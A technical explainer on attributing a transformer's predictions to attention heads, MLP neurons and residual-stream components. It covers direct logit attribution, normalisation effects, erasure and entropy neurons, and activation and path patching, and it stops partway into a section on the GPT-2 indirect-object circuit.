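# Attributing a transformer's output to attention heads and residual-stream components, and when low-activation components can be ignored

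## How heads, MLPs and the residual stream produce an output, and what "inactive" can mean

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, takes a sequence of text fragments and scores each entry in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Attribution means working out how much each internal part of the network contributed to a given score. These parts are mainly attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at one position at a time. Attribution is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into pieces a person can understand.

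*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model with 5,120 attention heads (64 in each of 80 layers) and 80 MLPs. With so many components, researchers often pick a cut-off and treat every component whose activation or score falls below it as absent. Whether this is safe depends on what the score measures, because a component can produce a large vector that barely affects the answer or a small one that the answer depends on.

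### The residual stream and what writes to it

The model first cuts its text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. This vector, the token's embedding, is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every layer then reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Leaving normalisation aside, one layer does this:

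$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), whose vocabulary most later work uses, describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The stream does no processing of its own. Later components can't overwrite an earlier contribution and can remove it only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

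An attention head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ from the residual stream $x_j$ at each position $j$. For each position $i$, it takes a weighted sum of these vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by an output projection to get $W_O r_i$, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$. To compute the attention weights $A_{ij}$, the head compares a query vector at position $i$ with a key vector at each position $j$, and the softmax function turns these comparisons into non-negative weights that sum to one. A head therefore always attends to at least one position, but it can still write almost nothing to the stream if the positions it attends to have value vectors near zero.

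Implementations usually stack the results of all heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as running each head separately and adding up the outputs, so we can speak of a single head's contribution.

An MLP's output similarly splits into one term per neuron. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, passes it through a non-linear function to get one number, the neuron's activation, and adds that number times a fixed output vector to the stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that most newer models encode token order inside the attention computation instead of adding a position vector at the start, and that many compute a neuron's activation as the product of two values computed from the stream. Even with these changes, the final stream is the embedding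 plus one term for every head and every neuron.

Some recent designs replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which *mHC* (2025) introduced, are one example. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, describes four such streams, with learned matrices that mix them differently for each token. A component's output then passes through every later mixing matrix before it reaches the end. Its contribution is still a well-defined term if those matrices are held at the values they took on the run in question, but knowing the vector a head added is no longer enough to determine what reaches the end. Peng, Rai and colleagues trained a 781-million-parameter model of this kind in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), and they point out that most interpretability techniques implicitly assume a single stream.

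### From the stream to a prediction

At the last position, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary token. The dot product of the normalised stream with a token's vector is that token's logit, or raw score. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

A single logit is hard to interpret because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits avoids this problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains that this difference equals the difference between the two tokens' log probabilities, and that it can be computed by projecting the residual stream onto a single direction, the first token's unembedding vector minus the second's.

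The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They gave GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model with 12 heads per layer, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and the plausible wrong one is "John". They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The measure leaves out all the other words the model might have produced, and the right name's own probability averaged only 49%.

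Normalisation prevents the logits from being an exact sum of fixed component contributions. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides the stream by the root mean square of its coordinates and then rescales each coordinate by a learned factor; LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first. Every component affects the divisor, so removing one slightly rescales the contributions of all the others. The usual remedy is to hold the divisor at its value from the actual run, which makes the logits an exact sum again. Estimates of how much this distorts the results vary. Lieberum and colleagues report that patching any one component of Chinchilla changes the divisor little, since the final layers dominate it, but they warn that this may fail for components in those layers. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error for every attention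 head in GPT-2 small. Contributions computed with a frozen divisor differed from the true direct effect by 49% of its average magnitude. I would therefore treat frozen-divisor numbers in small models as rough, and more useful for ranking heads than for measuring their exact shares.

### Activation size, direct effect and total effect

Three different quantities go by names like "contribution" or "importance".

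Activation size is the magnitude of what a component computes, usually the length (norm) of its output vector. Measuring it takes one ordinary run of the model, without referring to the answer.

Direct effect is the part of a component's influence that reaches the output without passing through any later component. One measures it by changing the component's output while holding everything else at its original value. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines direct effect formally and notes that only a component at the final token position can have a direct effect on the prediction there, because anything computed at an earlier position has to pass through at least one attention head first.

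A component's total effect is the change in the output when one alters the component and lets the model recompute everything downstream. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect, at least when the effects add.

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how much these can differ. Its residual stream has two coordinates and starts at (0, 0), and there is no normalisation. The logit difference is the dot product of the final stream with (2, 0), so it depends only on the first coordinate. Head A writes (0.1, 3.0) and head B writes (0.4, 0), which brings the stream to (0.5, 3.0). A later neuron reads the first coordinate, $x = 0.5$, computes $\max(0, 10x - 3) = 2$, and writes $2 \times (0.5, 0) = (1.0, 0)$. The stream ends at (1.5, 3.0), so the logit difference is 3.0.

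We can remove one head by setting its output to zero, which is one of several possible replacements. Without head A, the neuron's input is 0.4, its activation falls from 2 to 1, the first coordinate ends at 0.9, and the logit difference is 1.8. Without head B, the neuron's input is 0.1, which is too small to activate it, so the first coordinate stays at 0.1 and the logit difference drops to 0.2.

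| Component | Writes | Norm | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (0.1, 3.0) | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Head B | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Neuron | (1.0, 0) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A cut-off of 0.5 on the norm keeps A and drops B. That is the wrong way round: losing B costs 2.8 of the 3.0, and losing A costs 1.2. Nearly all of A's length lies along the second coordinate, which neither the neuron nor the logit difference depends on. (For another pair of tokens the second coordinate might be the one that counts, and A might then be decisive. Importance is always importance for some particular output.)

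Direct effect ranks the two heads correctly but understates both, because it omits their effects through the neuron. Applying the same cut-off of 0.5 to direct effects would drop A, which would remove 40% of the logit difference.

The direct effects in the table add up to 3.0, exactly the output logit difference, but the total effects of the two heads alone add up to 4.0. The neuron contributes 2.0 to the output, and that contribution depends on both heads. Removing A reduces it by 1.0, and removing B reduces it by 2.0, so the heads' total effects include 3.0 for a contribution of 2.0. A total effect measures how much the output changes when one component is removed and everything else is left in place, so it is not a share of the output.

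Activation size also depends on arbitrary choices in how the network stores its weights. Suppose the neuron computed $\max(0, x - 0.3)$ and wrote that value times (5, 0). The network would behave identically on every input, but the neuron's activation would be 0.2 instead of 2, so a cut-off of 0.5 on activations would now discard it. Similarly, doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output projection doesn't change what the head writes. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures a head's output before the output projection, so two heads that write equally long vectors to the stream can get different scores. The norm of the vector written to the stream is less prone to this problem, but it still doesn't account for direction.

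The three quantities differ in trained models, not only in contrived ones. McGrath and colleagues compared effects for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on factual prompts and found that direct and total effects disagreed in most layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. In the 70B Chinchilla model, on multiple-choice questions, Lieberum and colleagues found that total effect tracked direct effect "only somewhat". One head in layer 24 had a very large total effect, nearly all of it indirect, because it moved information that later heads needed to find the correct answer letter. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, for reasons the researchers couldn't fully explain. In general, a total effect can be smaller than the direct effect when later components offset what an earlier one writes.

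In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) selected heads by activation size. They defined a head's "contribution" as the norm of its output and picked the heads whose norm rose with how story-like a text was. They then ablated those heads and checked whether the model's prediction loss rose more on story-like texts. The two heads selected in GPT-2 small showed no such relation. The correlation between story-likeness and the rise in loss was 0.13 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B. Neurons selected by their activations gave much higher correlations, between 0.65 and 0.84. The comparison isn't quite fair to heads, because at most 28 heads were removed at a time, compared with thousands of neurons. Still, the selected heads' norms rose with story-likeness but were a poor guide to what removing those heads would do.

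Attention weights are an even less direct measure of effect on the output, since they describe only where a head reads from. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a small transformer whose input positions correspond to whole numbers. The position for 31 had the largest causal effect on the output but received almost no attention, while the position for 11, one of the two most attended primes, wasn't among the ten with the largest effects.

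### Why researchers use cut-offs anyway

Researchers use activation norms largely because they take less compute. One run of the model yields every component's norm, whereas measuring total effects properly takes a separate run for each component. Zhang and colleagues' survey calls this approach "magnitude analysis", which scores every component by its size and keeps those above a threshold or the top few. The survey recommends it only as a first-pass screen, because a large activation may be causally unnecessary, for instance when a later layer cancels it. A screen can also wrongly discard a component that matters, such as head B in the toy network. This error is harder to catch, because discarded components never reach the more careful test.

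People have other reasons for using a cut-off. Some want a readable circuit, a subset of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. Lieberum and colleagues found 45 heads and MLPs that made up 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter, few enough for a person to inspect. Others want to classify heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues score each head on its attention weights, value vectors or outputs, and call it potentially inactive when the score passes a threshold; which heads qualify depends on the score used. Skipping heads that do nothing on a given input would also save computation and memory.

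### Three strengths of the claim that a component is inert

A component is inert if removing it changes the output by less than a chosen tolerance, for a given set of inputs and a given set of other components removed at the same time. The tolerance is needed because removal nearly always changes the output by some amount.

The weakest claim is that, for one given text, removing the component moves the chosen output by no more than a stated amount. Removing the toy network's neuron changes nothing on any input whose first coordinate is at most 0.3, because the neuron then writes exactly zero. The claim does not cover other inputs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe an earlier finding by Guo and colleagues (2024) that zeroing a head in Llama-2-7B made no difference to the loss on Wikipedia text but did on text from GitHub. In their own experiments, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues choose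 a new set of heads to zero on every run of the model, which fits a claim about a single input.

A stronger claim, and the most common one in practice, is that removal changes little on average over a test set. This average can be small even when removal has a large effect on rare inputs. If the neuron switches on for one input in a hundred and removing it changes the output by 2.0 there, the average change is 0.02. Accuracy can hide more, because it counts only whether the right answer comes first. In the toy network, the right answer still wins by 1.8 without head A and by 0.2 without head B, so each head would look inert on that input if measured by accuracy, even though head B carries almost the whole margin. Measures that keep the size of the margin avoid this problem. One is the "importance" score in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026), which is the drop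 in the correct answer's logit margin when a component's activation is replaced by its average.

An average over a test set can be made more reliable while still depending on that set. *Certified Circuits* (2026) provides a statistical guarantee that a component's inclusion in a circuit, or exclusion from it, would not change under a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find the circuit. Components that can't be certified either way are also left out of the final circuit. This is because their status is uncertain, so their absence isn't evidence that they are inert.

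The strongest claim covers every input in a stated region, with all the other discarded components gone too. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it down precisely. Let $f_G$ be the full model, $f_C$ the circuit, $\alpha$ the fixed values that stand in for everything outside the circuit, and $Z$ a continuous region of inputs, such as all small perturbations of some chosen examples. The circuit is input-robust if

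$$\| f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

A companion condition varies the stand-in values instead. On the chosen examples, the circuit must stay within $\delta$ of the model for all values the discarded parts could take on inputs from $Z$. To check the first condition, the researchers join the model to a copy of the circuit with a shared input and use a verification program to bound the difference between their outputs. The companion condition needs a similar construction with separate inputs, and a single query can check both conditions.

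Whether a component counts as inert can depend on whether it is removed alone or together with others. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the Mary-and-John task when they knocked out any single MLP after the first, but not when they knocked out all of those MLPs together. Testing them one at a time would have classed every one as inert. Hadad and colleagues give a small logical example of the reverse. Three components output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the network combines them with exclusive-or, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel and the result is $x_2$. Removing either copy alone makes the answer wrong, but removing both leaves it right, so the copies are inert only as a pair.

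The strongest guarantees take a lot of computation, because each candidate removal may need its own verification run. Hadad and colleagues obtained such guarantees on standard vision models. In those models, circuits found by the usual sampling methods stopped matching the full model under very small changes to the input.

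## Reading contributions directly from the residual stream

The final residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so a single run of the model is enough to split a logit difference into one number per component. This method, called direct logit attribution, uses a decomposition from Elhage and colleagues.

Write the final stream at the last position as $r = e + \sum_k c_k$, where $e$ is the embedding and $c_k$ is the output of head or MLP $k$. The final LayerNorm divides the stream by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its coordinates. Its other steps, including a learned bias that it adds at the end, are linear or constant, so one can fold them into the unembedding. Let $d$ be the right token's unembedding vector minus the wrong token's, after this folding, and let $b$ collect the constants. Holding $\sigma$ at its value from the run then gives

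$$L = \frac{d \cdot r}{\sigma} + b = \frac{d \cdot e}{\sigma} + \sum_k \frac{d \cdot c_k}{\sigma} + b.$$

The term $d \cdot c_k / \sigma$ is the direct logit attribution of component $k$. In the toy network, which had no normalisation, these terms were the direct effects, 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0.

The fixed $\sigma$ is the only approximation. To get the exact direct effect, Baroni and colleagues subtract $c_k$ from the final stream and recompute the divisor. If the divisor without $c_k$ is $\sigma'$, the exact direct effect is

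$$\text{DE}_k = \frac{d \cdot r}{\sigma} - \frac{d \cdot (r - c_k)}{\sigma'} = \frac{d \cdot c_k}{\sigma'} + \frac{d \cdot r}{\sigma}\left(1 - \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\right).$$

Freezing the scale drops the last term, which can be large even when $c_k$ is orthogonal to $d$, because a component can change the logit difference just by changing the residual stream's norm.

Elhage and colleagues worked with small models that had no MLPs, and there they could split the output more finely than by component. If one records every attention pattern and then holds it fixed, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens. For a one-layer model, with $t_j$ standing for the token at position $j$, the logits at position $i$ are

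$$W_U W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E t_j.$$

The first term goes directly from embedding to unembedding and can only reflect which token tends to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Each remaining term is one head's contribution from attending to one earlier token. An MLP's non-linearity prevents this expansion, so in ordinary models researchers usually break the output down only into the outputs of individual components.

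The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, is a closely related method. It multiplies an intermediate state of the stream by the unembedding, which gives scores for the whole vocabulary instead of one logit difference. The stream after a given layer is the sum of everything written so far, so these scores are running totals of the attributions, up to the choice of scale. Many researchers also use the name for applying the unembedding to a single component's output.

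### A case where the readings agree with an intervention

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used the lens throughout a study of GPT-2 small and then checked it. They gave the model sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 makes sense. They scored the model by the total probability it gave to valid years minus the total it gave to invalid ones, and this difference averaged 81.7%. When they applied the lens to MLPs 9 and 10 (counting layers from 0), it showed raised scores only for years after the start year.

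Hanna and colleagues checked their lens results with path patching, which intervenes on chosen routes through the model. They replaced a component's direct contribution to the logits with the one it would have made for a start year ending in 01, and recorded how the logits changed. In this procedure, the normalisation's divisor is recomputed. For the three most important neurons of MLP 10, and for the top ten added together, the pattern across years matched the lens and only the magnitude differed. They report that the test also supports their lens results for whole heads and MLPs. On this task, at least, the frozen scale distorted the size of the contributions but not which years they favoured.

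The agreement covers only direct effects. The lens showed that several attention heads raised the start year, which is a wrong answer, above every other token in the vocabulary. Hanna and colleagues conclude that these heads pass the year to the MLPs, which then compute which years come later. Interpreting the projection as the heads' support for an answer would therefore misidentify their role, even though the projected value is correct.

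MLP 8 also worked mainly through later components. Patching its direct route to the logits lowered the model's performance by 14%, and patching its routes through later MLPs lowered it by 39%. For MLP 10, the drops were 56% and 16%. A ranking by direct effect would therefore place MLP 8 far below MLP 10 and leave out most of MLP 8's effect.

### What a small norm guarantees

The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

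$$\left|\frac{d \cdot c_k}{\sigma}\right| \le \frac{\|d\|\,\|c_k\|}{\sigma}.$$

If $\|d\| = 2$ and $\sigma = 10$, a component that writes a vector of norm 0.1 has a direct logit attribution between $-0.02$ and $0.02$. A large norm does not guarantee a large attribution, as head A in the toy network showed.

Letting the divisor change weakens the guarantee by only about a factor of two. If the stream has $H$ coordinates, removing $c_k$ changes $\sigma$ by at most $\|c_k\|/\sqrt{H}$, and $|d \cdot r|/\sigma$ is at most $\|d\|\sqrt{H}$. The term that the frozen scale drops is therefore at most $\|d\|\,\|c_k\|/\sigma'$, and

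$$|\text{DE}_k| \le \frac{2\,\|d\|\,\|c_k\|}{\sigma'}.$$

So a small output norm guarantees a small direct effect, but how small depends on the token pair (through $d$) and the position in the text (through $\sigma'$). Where the divisor $\sigma'$ is a tenth as large, the same norm cut-off allows a direct effect ten times as large. The residual stream's norm can vary that much within one text. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 models it is typically close to ten times as large at the first token as elsewhere. A cut-off on the ratio of a component's norm to the residual stream's norm at the same position would avoid this problem and require no extra runs.

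The bound also applies to only one component at a time. If 100 discarded components each contribute 0.02 logits in the same direction, their total of 2 logits changes the odds between the two tokens by a factor of about 7.4. If the signs were random, the total would typically be closer to 0.2. Adding up the discarded vectors and projecting the sum onto $d$ gives the actual total.

The neurons of MLP 10 are an example of weak contributions adding up in a real model. Hanna and colleagues found that patching most of its 3,072 neurons one at a time had almost no effect on performance. No single neuron computed greater-than, but the sum of the ten most important ones gave an imperfect version of it. Summing the top 100 gave a sharper version, and the top 200 a sharper one still. The neurons below the top ten were therefore useful as a group, even though a cut-off that kept only the ten strongest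 would have discarded them.

The bound also doesn't limit the total effect, because later layers can amplify a small vector. Elhage and colleagues describe the connection between two layers by "virtual weights", the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. If these are large in the direction a component writes, a short vector can produce a big change downstream. In the toy network, the bound for head B equaled its direct effect of 0.8 logits, but removing the head caused a drop of 2.8 logits.

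A component can also switch a later attention head on or off. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found a neuron in layer 4 of a GPT-2-style model that directs a head in layer 5 towards the first token. When they deleted the neuron's contribution from that head's input, the head attended less to the first token and wrote a longer vector. Projecting the neuron's output directly onto the logits does not capture that change.

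### Erasure in GELU-4L

Direct logit attribution can also credit a component for something that a later component removes. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion and thought it might happen because the residual stream is short of room. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a concrete case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream. To measure how much of a vector $b$ is present in a vector $a$, they used the projection ratio

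$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

They followed the output of head 2 in layer 0 through the model on 300 random samples of training text. The ratio stayed at about 1 from the point where the head wrote its output through layer 1, so the output was still fully present. The attention heads in layer 2 reduced the ratio to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to the output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it.

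Opposite directions could be a coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to the early head. They subtracted the early head's output from the stream that the six heads used to compute their value vectors, and changed nothing else. The ratio after the layer 2 attention heads rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so about 85% of the erasure in that layer depended on the later heads reading the early head's output.

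Across 30 samples, the early head's attributions had a correlation of −0.70 with those of the six later heads. The comparison covered the model's top two predictions at every position and used only the part of the later heads' output that depended on the early head. For each logit attributed to the early head, the later heads subtracted about 0.61 logits on average.

The most telling test used four prompts designed to produce misleading attributions. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", after which the model favoured "bottom" over "top" by 1.07 logits. Direct logit attribution attributed part of that preference to the early head. But when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text instead, its attribution hardly changed across 300 random texts. The head's output pointed towards "bottom" regardless of the text. The same swap drastically changed the attributions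 of other heads that had high attributions on these prompts.

The attribution correctly shows that the early head's vector favours "bottom" when every later component is held at its recorded output. In an actual run, the later heads' outputs change too, and they cancel most of whatever the early head writes. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing on prompts with different right answers, so that a constant bias averages out, and adding activation patching to capture indirect effects.

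Cancellation causes a problem for cut-offs. The six erasing heads each remove about 15% of the vector on average, so a cut-off on individual attributions might keep the early head and discard several of the heads that cancel it. The reduced model would then contain a vector that the full model removes. Janiak and colleagues didn't test this, and they studied one head in one small model, on prompts chosen because the right answer's unembedding vector lined up with the head's output. Their result shows that the failure can happen but doesn't establish how often.

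Larger models show hints of erasure. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all of the most frequently active neurons in GPT-2-style models have output weights pointing nearly opposite to their input weights, as would a neuron that deletes what it reads. They list this among the results they don't fully understand.

### Entropy neurons

A low attribution can be just as misleading. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of a retrained GPT-2 Medium whose weights had the 15th-largest norm in the model, yet whose output vector had the most uniform effect on the logits of any neuron. Training had penalised large weights, so a neuron with weights this large was probably doing something useful. A last-layer neuron can only act on the output, but this one's projection onto the logits was close to zero.

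Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly large values and compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The normalisation scale rose sharply, the right token mostly kept its rank, and the model's probabilities became more evenly spread. Entropy is the standard measure of that spread, hence the name "entropy neuron". They cautioned that forcing an activation to a chosen value doesn't show how the model normally uses the neuron. In some cases, raising the activation reduced the entropy.

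Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how entropy neurons work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, but about a dozen of those dimensions have almost no direct effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these dimensions. Their output increases the residual stream's norm, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logit differences shrink together.

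If such a neuron raised the divisor by 20%, the average logit difference of 3.56 in the Mary-and-John task would fall to about 2.97, making "Mary" about 19 times as probable as "John" instead of 35 times. This could happen even if the neuron's direct logit attribution were zero.

To measure this at natural activation levels, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average over a dataset of 25,600 tokens. They recorded the change in the model's loss twice, once with the final divisor free to change and once with it frozen. The two measurements hardly differed for 100 random last-layer neurons, but they differed substantially for the six entropy neurons. For some of the entropy neurons, the frozen measurement captured only a small fraction of the effect. They call the frozen measurement the "direct effect", but in this report's terms the whole effect is direct because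 no component comes after these neurons, so freezing the divisor misses part of it. They found similar neurons in several other models, including Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B.

Ignoring neurons with low direct logit attribution would discard those that affect the output mainly by changing the normalization divisor. Ignoring neurons that write short vectors would be safer, since a neuron has to write a long vector to change the divisor noticeably. Selecting by activation alone might not be safer, because a neuron with large output weights can write a long vector even when its activation is modest.

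Large weights aren't a reliable sign of entropy neurons, though. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) report that the neurons in Llama-3-8B with the other signs have smaller weight norms than the rest of the layer. They also gave models a false statement followed by the same statement without its last word, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". Replacing the entropy neurons' activations with their averages sometimes changed the answer itself.

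Removing 12 neurons from Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model, switched it to the false answer on 2.5% of the prompts where it had originally given neither the true answer nor the false one, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Where it had originally given the true answer, it switched on only 0.4% of prompts, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. A uniform change of scale can't reorder the tokens, except possibly through the normalisation's bias, so most of these switches must come from the little that the neurons write outside the neglected subspace. Such a small contribution would change the answer only when the leading tokens are nearly tied, which fits the small number of switches.

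### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through the LayerNorm divisor, they should lose their effect in a model whose divisor never changes. Baroni and colleagues built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned briefly after each replacement so the model could adjust.

The same three entropy neurons (also called confidence neurons) appear in the original GPT-2 Medium, in the version without LayerNorm, and in a control that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm. In the original model, replacing each neuron's activation with its average changed the loss for all three neurons. The effect was weaker in the control, so the fine-tuning itself accounts for some of the decline, and it vanished in the version without LayerNorm. The neurons' activations and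 their projections onto the logits would not show in which versions the neurons affect the loss.

The versions without LayerNorm were also overconfident, and average output entropy in GPT-2 Medium fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues suspect that disabling the entropy neurons explains only part of the overconfidence.

The same models allow a clean test of direct logit attribution. Because their divisor is constant, freezing the scale is no longer an approximation, and the error fell from 49% in GPT-2 small to exactly zero. The fine-tuned control had an error of 58%, so the drop came from removing LayerNorm rather than from fine-tuning. Baroni and colleagues measured these errors only on the correct token's logit. Freezing the scale omits a term proportional to the measured quantity, and a single logit can be far from zero for reasons that all tokens share. The error for logit differences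 may therefore be smaller, but they didn't report it.

Removing LayerNorm raised average loss by only 0.03 to 0.10 on a filtered test set, which excluded texts containing tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. On the unfiltered set, the largest model's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130 because the model was wildly overconfident on a few texts. Its median loss barely changed, from 1.01 to 1.09. The filtered results alone would suggest that LayerNorm's changing divisor had almost no effect.

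Removing LayerNorm did not similarly improve attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an intervention from gradients. Researchers had suspected LayerNorm of causing many of its errors. Baroni and colleagues compared its estimates with actual activation patching on 480 Mary-and-John prompts, intervening on the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small. The estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm, so the errors probably come from the model's other non-linear steps.

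## Replacing activations: ablation, activation patching and path patching

Direct logit attribution holds every later component at its recorded output, so it can't show how those components would respond if an earlier one changed. Testing this requires replacing the earlier component's output, rerunning the rest of the model and seeing how the model's output changes. The result depends on the replacement, so a component can look essential with one replacement and irrelevant with another.

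### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement from a run of the same model on a different prompt. It has four steps.

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", $L_{\text{clean}}$.
2. Run it on a contrasting prompt, such as the same sentence ending in "Mary gave a drink to". Save every component's output and record the logit difference for the same two names, $L_{\text{con}}$.
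3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace one component's output with the saved one. Everything downstream computes as usual from the altered stream.
4. Record the new logit difference, $L_{\text{patch}}$, and normalise the change:

$$E = \frac{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{patch}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{con}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it had as much effect as changing the whole prompt. If the three logit differences are 3.5, −3.5 and 1.4, the score is 2.1/7, or 0.3. A negative score means the patch strengthened the right answer.

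The tokens of the two prompts have to line up. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models (networks that score a language model's answers), pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. The two answers can differ in length, so the library copies activations only along the stretch they share.

One can also patch in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the contrasting one, and measure how much of the right answer returns. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this denoising, and calls the procedure above noising. Noising tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give opposite results. If two heads both supply the right name and either one is enough, noising one of them leaves the answer intact, so both heads score 0 and a cut-off on noising scores would discard them both. Yet denoising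 either one restores the answer in full. If the model needs both heads, noising either one destroys the answer, and denoising only one restores nothing.

The choice of measure can also determine whether a component passes a cut-off. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends including at least one measure that is roughly linear in the logits, because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. If only two answers are possible, lowering the logit difference from 5 to 4 reduces the right answer's probability by about 1 percentage point, while lowering the difference from 1 to 0 reduces the probability by about 23 points. The logit difference falls by one in both cases, but a cut-off of 5 points would keep the component only in the second.

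*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared measures and ways of constructing the contrasting run in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that these choices could change the interpretation. It recommends constructing the run by replacing tokens with other tokens, and gives tentative evidence that some other methods make a model behave in ways it normally wouldn't.

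### Path patching

Activation patching measures a total effect, because everything after the patched component can change in response. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for the Mary-and-John task, restricts the change to chosen routes. It requires choosing a sender (the head whose output changes) and a receiver (the place that change is allowed to reach, such as a later head's query).

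1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the contrasting prompt, and cache all activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the contrasting run. Freeze every component outside the chosen route at its original value.
3. Record what the receiver computes in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more. Leave the sender alone, give the receiver the recorded value, and let everything after the receiver respond.
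5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unaltered model.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, nothing remains to respond except the unembedding, and the comparison gives the sender's direct effect.

The toy network from the first section shows the separation. On its original input, head A writes (0.1, 3.0), head B writes (0.4, 0), and a later neuron adds (1.0, 0), for a logit difference of 3.0. On a contrasting input, A writes the same vector but B writes (−0.1, 0). The heads' first coordinates sum to zero, so the neuron stays off and the logit difference is 0. Patching B's output from the contrasting input into the original run lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 0, so B's total effect is 3.0 and its score is 1.

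Path patching restricts the route that B's change can take. If we freeze the neuron at its original output, B's change reaches only the final stream and the logit difference falls to 2.0, so the direct effect is 1.0. If B's change reaches only the neuron's input, the neuron switches off but B's own contribution to the final stream stays the same. The logit difference then falls to 1.0, so the indirect effect is 2.0. The two effects add up to the total effect here because the toy network's output is linear in its final stream.

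Wang and colleagues froze only the attention heads in step 2 and recomputed the MLPs and the normalisation. Under this rule, the toy neuron would respond, and all 3.0 of B's effect would count as direct. Their "direct effect" therefore includes paths through MLPs and can differ from the same head's direct logit attribution.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues paired each Mary-and-John sentence with one that had the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". The second sentence keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name, which the model uses to determine whom to rule out. They averaged over more than 200 pairs and worked backwards from the logits.

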